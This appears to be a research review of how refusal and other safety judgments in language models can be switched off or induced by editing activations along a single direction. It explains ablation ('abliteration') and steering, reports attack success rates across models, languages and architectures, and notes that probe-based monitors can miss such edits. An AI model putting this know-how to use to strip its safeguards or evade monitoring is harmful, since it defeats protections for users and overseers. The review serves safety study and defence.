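# Single-Direction Vulnerabilities in the Safety Judgments of Language Models

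## What does it mean for one direction to decide a model's judgment?

Large language models sort requests and answers as part of their ordinary work. A chat model answers a request or refuses it. A guard model, which is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, lets a message through or flags it, and a judge model scores or compares answers. Developers put a good deal of training into these behaviours, and one might expect that training to spread its effects so widely through the network that no small change could undo them. Since about 2024, however, researchers who can edit a model's internals have found that some of these outputs change when they shift the model's internal state along a single line. A model with this property has a single-direction vulnerability. ("Judgment" in what follows means only the output itself: refuse or comply, safe or unsafe, answer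 A or answer B. The word carries no claim that a model deliberates.)

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation, and they call the running total the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next roughly as

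$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{Attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each token's list on its own. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, according to Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*

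Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a vector that one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. This also applies to a vector that a researcher adds from outside.

### Concepts as directions

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, given by a vector of length one, and the dot product of the activation with that vector gives the activation's position along the line. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store concepts as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as having a position along thousands of directions at once, many of which training has made correspond to features that help the model predict text. The space has room for so many because two directions picked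 at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/64, so moving an activation along one barely changes its position along the other.

The idea that features are directions goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". It has never held everywhere. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because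 its defenders can say that any counterexample is simply not one of the features that are directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers who make such a claim to specify the model, the place in the network, the concept and the test data.

A linear direction can represent a slightly different concept from the one researchers have in mind. In one study, researchers trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello and then tried to recover the board from its activations with a linear formula. Accuracy was 62 to 75% when they tried to identify which stones were black and which were white, but reached 99% when they tried to identify which stones belonged to the player about to move. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by their color. Researchers could easily confuse "harmful" and "should refuse" in the same way.

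### Finding a direction and editing along it

The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its own length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, with $\alpha$ setting the sign and strength of the push:

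$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Directional ablation removes whatever component of the activation lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

A probe changes nothing in the model. It is a small classifier that someone trains on stored activations to predict a property, and in its linear form it is a weighted sum plus a constant:

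$$s = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

Suppose a toy model represents each request as an activation (x, y) and labels it "harmful" whenever the readout $0.8x + 0.6y - 2$ is positive. A harmful request with activation (3, 1) has a readout of 2.4 + 0.6 − 2 = +1.0, so the model labels it "harmful". Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the activation to (0, 1) and lowers the readout to 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the label becomes "safe" even though the text of the request is unchanged.

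Difference-in-means would also have given the first coordinate as the direction to remove. If harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (0.5, 1), the difference is (2.5, 0), which points along that coordinate. Steering with the same difference can turn a harmless label into a harmful one, since a harmless request at (0.5, 1) scores −1.0 and adding (2.5, 0) moves it to (3, 1), which is labeled "harmful". Removing the second coordinate from the harmful request leaves a score of +0.4, so its label doesn't change. Both coordinates affect the score, but only removing the first overturns this judgment.

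In a real model, many non-linear layers lie between an edit in the middle of the network and the output, so researchers can't work out the edit's effect by hand and have to run the edited model to see it.

### Readable, causal and used

The common claim that a model "has a direction for" harm, truth or refusal can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The judgment may be *readable*, meaning that the activation's position along the direction predicts it. The direction may be *causal*, meaning that moving the activation along it changes the judgment. Or the model may *use* the direction, meaning that its ordinary judgments depend on it when nobody intervenes. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a study of 64 open judge and reward models, explicitly separates these claims. It shows that human preferences are readable from the activations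 and that editing the activations changes verdicts, but it leaves open whether the judges use what a probe can read.

Probes supply the evidence for readability, but they can overstate it. A probe with thousands of weights can score well by memorising which words appeared with which label. Researchers therefore also train probes on random labels and see how much worse they do, a check that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as a control task. A probe can also learn the wrong property. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to report the position of a target object. If every target in the training data was a red mug, a probe that always reports the mug's position will appear accurate. Similarly, a harmfulness probe trained on weapons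 questions and cooking questions could be detecting the topic of weapons instead of harmfulness.

Even an accurate probe may read something that has no effect on the output. If the toy activation had a third number, equal to 5 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, a probe on that number would be perfect. But if the readout gave the number a weight of zero, deleting it would change nothing. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations "epiphenomenal", and they seem to be common. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions that most affect later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with the probes' directions improved substantially. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a truthfulness probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many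 rarely active features. Deleting features chosen using data on how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, and deleting the features most closely aligned with the probe flipped it only about a third as often.

Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports tasks on which steering works although the model's own output layer cannot decode the answer when applied to the middle of the network. Among Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, how early in the network an edit could flip the verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict, so a good probe is a poor guide to where a model is vulnerable.

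Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than probing it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) explained the reasoning for language models: if a model relies on a property for a task, removing that property should hurt its performance. The paper found that high probe accuracy did not imply such reliance. Steering and directional ablation are tests of the same type, and they support the claim that a direction is causal if the experimenter has ruled out a more mundane explanation.

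### Why a random direction is the necessary control

Another explanation is that steering a model strongly in any direction may break it. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering along a random direction can raise the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 0% to between 1 and 13%. A ten-point rise after an edit along a supposed refusal direction would therefore be weak evidence that the direction controls refusal. The experimenter has to repeat the edit with a random direction and compare the results.

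The random vector must be as long as the real one, because longer pushes disturb a model more. In the toy model, a push of length 2.5 along (1, 0) caused a harmless request to be classified as harmful. A push of the same length along (0.6, −0.8) moves (0.5, 1) to (2, −1) and leaves the score at −1.0. In two dimensions, one has to choose such a direction deliberately, but in 4,096 dimensions a random push of this length would typically change the score of such a readout by about 0.04. If a random push still changes a real model's output, the likely cause is general disruption, and the experimenter should subtract that change from the chosen direction's effect.

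Directions learned from data mostly pass this test. For refusal, *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that edits confined to two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. Raj tested 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours, including refusal. The learned directions moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average. Raj also tested random directions of equal length, directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the learned ones did. The average effect of each control was close to zero.

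A single random direction is a weak control, though. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at high strengths. The learned direction's effect was still 18 to 34 points larger, so the conclusion held, but a weaker effect might not have supported it. Raj, by contrast, drew 20 random directions for each setting.

A direction that has a larger effect than random ones also may not represent the concept it is named after. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random ones on questions with lettered answers. The effect was large with the original lettering (4.94 on a standardised scale) and vanished when the experimenters reversed the letters. Evidently the vectors carried information about the letters as well as the meaning of the answers.

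### From causal to used

Showing that a model uses a direction is much harder. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give the clearest picture of what it would take in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves in a small puzzle and write down the current state after each move. Then they flipped one bit of that state inside the activation and left the written text alone. If the model computes from that internal value, the next state it writes must be the one that the next move produces from the flipped state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match.

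Shih and colleagues found a different pattern in ordinary steering. They tested two steering vectors that worked well, one for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and one for translating English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that the task normally causes in the activation. At full length, they achieved 54% and 82% of the reference effect, but when shrunk to the length of the normal change, they achieved less than 2%. Replacing the activation at that one layer with the one the model naturally has when it does the task also had almost no effect. So the vectors controlled the output by putting the model into a state that it probably never reaches on its own.

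The two models also differed in how much the exact direction mattered. In Llama, only the task vector had much effect. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors of equal length worked at least as well as the task vector, while a random vector was much weaker. An experimenter who had compared only with random vectors would have concluded that the Qwen effect was specific to the task vector. A careful study should therefore use both random vectors and other meaningful ones as controls.

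### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues describe the refusal direction as "both necessary and sufficient", based on experiments with 13 open chat models. They call it necessary because removing it (ablation) largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and sufficient because adding it (steering) caused refusals of harmless ones. Both terms are weaker here than in logic, because the effects are matters of degree, measured on particular models and test requests.

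These tests do not show that the direction is the only one. A toy request at (2.4, 1) scores +0.52, and removing either coordinate makes it "safe" (removing the second leaves −0.08), so both directions are "necessary" for the original judgment. Both are also "sufficient". For example, adding 2.5 to the second coordinate of the harmless request at (0.5, 1) raises its score to +0.5. A negative result is also inconclusive, because a model that stores the same information in two places could lose either copy without changing its judgment. The tests also do not show what a direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that theirs might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

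Someone who wants to switch off a model's refusals needs a direction that has a causal effect on them. It doesn't matter to them whether the model ordinarily uses that direction or whether five others would have worked as well. A developer who builds a monitor on a probe has a harder problem, because the probe shows only that a judgment can be read from the model's activations. An edit could change the model's behavior without changing the probe's output, or change the output without changing the behavior.

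## What did the refusal experiments show?

The founding result came in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers trained Qwen and Yi to refuse through fine-tuning, and the others through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The direction appeared in both groups, so it isn't specific to one training method.

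### The design of the 2024 study

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The averages differ between layers and tokens, which gives many candidate directions, so they used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one. Removing a good candidate had to reduce refusals while barely changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests, and adding it had to cause refusals. They also excluded candidates from the last layers, because a direction there may represent little more than the "I" of "I cannot", and deleting it could block that phrase without affecting the model's decision to refuse.

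Arditi and colleagues ran the final tests on new requests, because the best of many candidate directions will look good on the data used to select it. They tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and disinformation, and adding it on 100 harmless requests.

The researchers scored answers to harmful requests by counting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and separately by using Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta. Either score can mislead on its own. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model used no stock phrase but explained that there is no such evidence. Another began with a stock refusal and then supplied the harmful material.

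The unedited models refused nearly all of the harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary questions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

### Why test both removal and addition?

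Both tests have weaknesses. Removing the direction may damage the model so that it stops doing much of what its developers trained it to do, including refusing. Adding the direction, like the steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, may work by putting the model into a state that it never normally reaches.

A direction that passes both tests is harder to explain away. General damage might suppress refusals, but it would not produce a fluent, on-topic refusal of a question about yoga. Arditi and colleagues also added a fairly modest vector, only as long as the average gap between harmful and harmless requests. But they added it at every token, so the edit as a whole may still have gone beyond anything a real request causes.

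The effect of adding the direction varied a lot between models. On the requests used to select it, adding the direction to Llama 3 8B raised the average log-odds that the answer would open like a refusal to 7.7, where zero means an even chance. In Llama 3 70B the figure was 0.1, though the direction is described as "sufficient" for refusal in both models.

Another experiment gives evidence on whether models use the direction when nobody edits them. Arditi and colleagues had a string of text that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests when appended to them. They ran 128 harmful requests with this string, with a random string of the same length, and with neither. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction with the random string and with no string, but with the effective string they closely resembled those of harmless requests. So the position along the direction changed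 with the model's behaviour, without anyone editing the activations. This is a correlation from one string and one small model, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim that models use the direction.

### Does removal fully overturn refusal?

A single edit overturned refusals much more completely in some models than in others. Arditi and colleagues tested six of the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a separate classifier to judge whether each attack had succeeded. They ran the test with and without the default system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message.

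| Model | Attack success, no edit | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edit overturned nearly all of Qwen's refusals, but far from all of Llama 2's when that model used its default prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter version, more than 95% of the attacks still failed.

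The difference in attack success between Llama 2 and Qwen apparently comes from how strongly the two families respond to system prompts, rather than from the wording of their default prompts. Llama 2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. When Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, attack success averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

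A written instruction can probably make Llama 2 withhold harmful answers through some mechanism that does not depend on the removed direction. If so, the edit disables the refusals a model produces by default, but not every refusal it can produce. This offers little protection, because anyone who can edit a model can also leave out its system prompt. Still, between 16% and 39% of attacks failed even under whichever prompt condition favoured the edit, though some of those failures may be useless answers rather than refusals.

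### Effects on the model's other abilities

Anyone with a model's weights can edit them to make the change permanent, a technique practitioners call "abliteration". Arditi and colleagues ran edited versions of all 13 models on six standard tests, and on five of these the average loss was under one percentage point. However, Qwen 7B's score fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Yi 34B had smaller but statistically significant losses on two tests.

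The sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Accuracy fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by about 3 on average, so an edit that appears to remove only refusals also makes a model a little less truthful. Arditi and colleagues point out that the questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics on which models with and without safeguards might well answer differently. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The refusal direction might also help a model correct false premises, which would make its role somewhat broader than refusal.

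### Other languages

Arditi and colleagues worked in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the instructions into 13 other languages and tested whether a direction found in one language works in the others. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages, across models from four families. Removing a direction found in German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to close to or above 90% in nearly every language. When the English direction was added instead, Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages.

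Yoruba was a partial exception. Before any edit, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 1.9% in English, so there was little refusal to remove. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, compared with near-zero rates in the other languages.

Although the same direction controls refusal in every language, models refuse much less in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in the activations when they are not in English. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. Yoruba had a higher score than German, at 0.32, but the model complied with far more harmful requests in Yoruba.

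In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) offer a more specific explanation, based on a study of 18 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate for translated requests rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training data to over 70% in those with less. Probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all but the least-resourced group, but the activations often did not move far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, even the probes fell to near chance in the late layers. The success rates may be somewhat inflated, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success and screened answers for language and length but not for whether they made sense. The general picture is still that models share the refusal direction across languages, but whether a harmful request activates it depends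 on how well the model handles the language.

All of these requests were originally written in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that what deserves a refusal can differ between cultures and legal systems. Translated requests cannot show whether the direction also covers harms that an English dataset leaves out.

### Other architectures

The 13 models in the original study are all transformers that write from left to right, one token at a time. Diffusion language models instead start from an answer made up of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, and every token can draw on the whole text. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied the removal test to three of them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 0% in LLaDA 8B and from 98% to 7% in LLaDA 1.5.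 The share of answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell less far, to 16% and 19%. The third model, MMaDA, refused only 26% of the requests to begin with, so its drop to 16% is weak evidence. In LLaDA 8B, a direction found in English also worked in Chinese, and vice versa. Their main experiments only remove the direction, so they support the claim that it is necessary for refusal but don't test whether it is sufficient.

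Shnaidman and colleagues also took the direction from LLaDA 8B and removed it from Llama 3 8B, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that the two architectures represent safety differently. But a direction is a list of numbers in one model's coordinates, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates, even if they represent the same thing.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) ran the same prompts through two models and computed the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. Because a rotation cannot stretch a space, it has little freedom to create a refusal direction that was not already there. They then mapped Llama 3.1 8B's refusal direction into models that do not rely on attention alone to pass information between tokens, and removed it there. As a control, they put a random direction through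 the same procedure.

| Model | How it passes information between tokens | Attack success, no edit | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space (a running summary of the text) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent (a different kind of running summary) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 7B, edited at its state-space parts | Hybrid | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
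| Zamba2 7B, edited at its attention parts | Hybrid | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the random direction had no effect and the carried-over direction had about as much effect as the model's own (41.5%), but over half of the attacks still failed. In RWKV-6, the random control accounts for more than half of the increase, which leaves about 22 points for the refusal direction. In Zamba2, nearly all of the effect came from one type of component.

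A weak result can mean that refusal does not depend on a single direction, or that the experimenters estimated the direction poorly, so it does not show that refusal is less concentrated in these architectures. Bosco and Srinivasan's edits were also only partly effective in transformers. Removing Llama 3.1 8B's own direction raised attack success from 2.5% to only 50.5%, whereas using a direction carried into the same model from Falcon-Mamba, with a more flexible map than a rotation, raised it to 79.0%. The direction estimated from a model itself is evidently not always the best one.

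The addition test also worked in all four architecture types, where Bosco and Srinivasan used it to reduce the success of attacks written into the prompt. Their results differ on one point from those of Arditi and colleagues, who estimated directions from the residual stream. When Bosco and Srinivasan did the same, the models mostly produced broken text at the strengths they used. The test worked when they estimated directions from a layer's output, before the model adds that output to the stream.

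### Images

Many newer chat models also accept images, usually by converting them into tokens for a language model that can already refuse requests. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) asked whether a refusal direction found with text alone would work on images. They amplified it in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B while the models captioned safe and unsafe images. In the vast majority of layers, the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction carries over to images.

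The refusal direction carries over imprecisely from text to images, though. Amplifying it at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. D'Incà and colleagues found that the activations for both safe and unsafe images lay well towards the refusal end of the direction, partly because the inputs were images. They estimated this shared component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, and subtracting it separated safe from unsafe images much better. The direction had seemed to stand for refusal because the text experiments never varied the type of input. The image experiments only added the direction to strengthen refusal, so they did not repeat the part of the original test that removed it.

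### Newer models and closed models

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and developers could have made refusal more robust since then. Papers on defences are a useful source here, because they have to measure undefended models for comparison. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, which proposes a way to train models against this edit, report such baselines for eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 14B from 2025. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. After plain removal of the difference-in-means direction, the average score was 0.455, and for Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.801. (These are graded scores, so one cannot compare them directly with the attack success rates above.)

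Brugere and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2 1B the score ranged from 0.29 to 0.76 depending on which token they took the direction from. The average of 0.455 suggests that many current models partly resist the edit, but much of that apparent resistance could therefore be due to poor estimation of the direction, as in Bosco and Srinivasan's results. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which covers models released in 2026, compared older and newer releases of open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and found that removing refusals has not become uniformly harder.

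None of these studies tested a closed frontier model, such as the strongest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The removal and addition tests require white-box access, which outside researchers do not normally have, so the companies are best placed to run them. Arditi and colleagues, whose largest model had 72 billion parameters, caution that their findings may not hold for proprietary or larger models. The replications make it likely that concentrated refusal is a common product of current training methods, and closed models may well share it. But these experiments do not establish whether one direction controls refusal in those models, how much refusal would remain after its removal, or what other abilities would suffer.

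## Is refusal really controlled by a single direction?

Arditi and colleagues used the phrase "a single direction" in the title of their 2024 paper, and much of the later work has disputed it. "Single" can mean three things: that only one direction controls refusal, that editing one direction is enough to change the model's behaviour, or that edits along different directions all produce the same behaviour. The first claim has failed wherever researchers have looked for other directions. The second holds for harmful requests in most, but not all, of the models tested. The third is roughly true if behaviour means only whether the model refuses, but the reasons it gives differ depending on which direction is edited.

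### Searching for more directions

Difference-in-means gives exactly one direction for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals, removing it stopped them, and removing it barely changed the answers to harmless requests. In seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions removed refusals about as well as difference-in-means did, and the attack success rates differed by at most three points.

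The optimised directions also did less damage. Arditi and colleagues' edited models all lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the optimised directions reduced that loss by 40% on average. So a good part of the loss probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from the absence of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular directions at once, requiring that every mixture of them also control refusal. The set of all such mixtures is a cone:

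$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 \mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \lambda_N \mathbf{b}_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \text{ without the zero vector}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}_1$ to $\mathbf{b}_N$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. N is the dimension of the cone. A one-dimensional cone is the original single direction, a two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional cone resembles the corner of a room. The coefficients can't be negative, because subtracting one refusal direction would counteract the others.

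To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and removed each one in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the dimension grew, and this decline was faster in small models. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model supported larger cones than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, perhaps because its activations contain 5,120 numbers instead of 1,536, which leaves more room for perpendicular directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions, and the advantage of having several directions to choose from levelled off at four.

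The number of refusal dimensions in a model also depends on the test and the standard of success. Nearly all directions caused refusals when added, even in the largest cones, but many of them failed the removal test.

A cone does not imply several mechanisms, either. The toy model from the first section labels a request "harmful" when 0.8x + 0.6y − 2 is positive. Adding a vector of length 2.5 along any direction in the cone between the two coordinate axes makes the model label the harmless request at (0.5, 1) "harmful", and removing any of these directions from the request at (2.4, 1) makes the model label it "safe". The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional cone for these two requests, even though it computes only one weighted sum.

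### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

One might hope to count mechanisms by counting perpendicular directions. If $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular unit vectors, removing $\mathbf{v}$ from an activation leaves its position along $\mathbf{r}$ unchanged:

$$\mathbf{r} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

This is only guaranteed at the layer of the edit. Every later layer adds an update computed from the whole activation, and that update can depend on $\mathbf{v}$ and point along $\mathbf{r}$. Suppose the next layer adds half of an activation's position along $\mathbf{v}$ to its position along $\mathbf{r}$. An activation that enters at 1 along $\mathbf{r}$ and 2 along $\mathbf{v}$ will leave at 2 along $\mathbf{r}$, or at 1 if $\mathbf{v}$ is removed first.

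Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other, at any of the layers considered. Writing $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{v}}$ for the activation at layer $l$ after the removal of $\mathbf{v}$, the condition is

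$$\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{r}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{v}}, \mathbf{r}) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{v}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{r}}, \mathbf{v})$$

They penalised departures from this condition during the search, so the independence is only approximate. They still found several such directions, each more effective than a random vector, although the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. The researchers also showed that changing the text of a request could shift the activations along the first independent direction, so inputs can reach it.

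They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, which goes a little further than the evidence. Their experiments are good evidence that refusal has several separate inputs, but they don't show whether a model makes several separate decisions to refuse. They trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Representational independence also describes only how two directions affect each other, so two independent directions may still feed the same decision. In the toy model, removing one coordinate leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the score further than removing either one, but both go into one sum.

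### Eleven kinds of refusal

The early experiments left out refusals that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some involve harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others ask for something the model can't do, treat it as a person, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. One category covers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

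The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it ranged from −0.06 for incomplete requests and over-refusal to 0.92 for hate speech and crime. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, since new samples from the same category gave directions with similarities of about 0.95 or more. Still, most of the directions overlap considerably, because random directions would have similarities near zero. They form two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't fulfil or can't make sense of.

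Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma along each direction in turn. The ranges below cover all 11.

| Strength of steering | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| Medium | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| Strong | 98–100% | 88–100% |

(The harmless requests deliberately included many that the model had wrongly refused before, so over-refusal is higher here than in ordinary use.)

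They describe the directions as a single control knob that increases refusal and over-refusal together, whichever direction one uses. The strong setting is poor evidence for this, because a model that refuses everything looks the same whichever direction caused it. The medium setting is more informative, and over-refusal rates there differ by a factor of two, partly because the safety directions take effect at lower strengths. The general pattern holds, since no direction kept over-refusal low as the strength increased, but "nearly the same trade-off" is a better description than "the same".

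Directions with a similarity of only about 0.5 can have very similar effects. In the toy model, adding (1, 2) to the harmless request at (0.5, 1) raises its score to +1.0, exactly as adding (2.5, 0) did, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.45. The scores match because the difference between the two vectors has no effect on the readout.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general. For small pushes, the change in a model's output is approximately $J\mathbf{v}$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to the activation. If $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, then $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0$ have the same effect, and any such nonzero $\mathbf{v}_0$ yields infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. The paper also compares two ways of computing vectors for traits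 such as formality and politeness. The paired vectors had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32 but differed little in their effect on the text. This experiment is weaker evidence than the mathematics because two vectors that both do very little would also look equivalent, and it did not cover refusal. The mathematics still implies that we cannot infer the number of mechanisms from the number of directions that work.

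### Removal separates what steering does not

Joad and colleagues got a different result when they removed a safety direction. Gemma then refused 0 to 15% of requests in the safety categories, but still refused 34 to 45% in the four non-safety categories. Gemma had originally refused every request in the test, so removing the direction also stopped more than half of its non-safety refusals. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B also kept refusing many non-safety requests, mostly at rates of about 30 to 50%, though Llama still refused 43% of requests in one safety category.

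On a separate pool of requests, a safety direction eliminated 96% of Gemma's safety refusals and 25% of its other refusals. In Qwen 7B, the figures were 92% and 76%. How selectively a safety direction removes safety refusals therefore depends heavily on the model.

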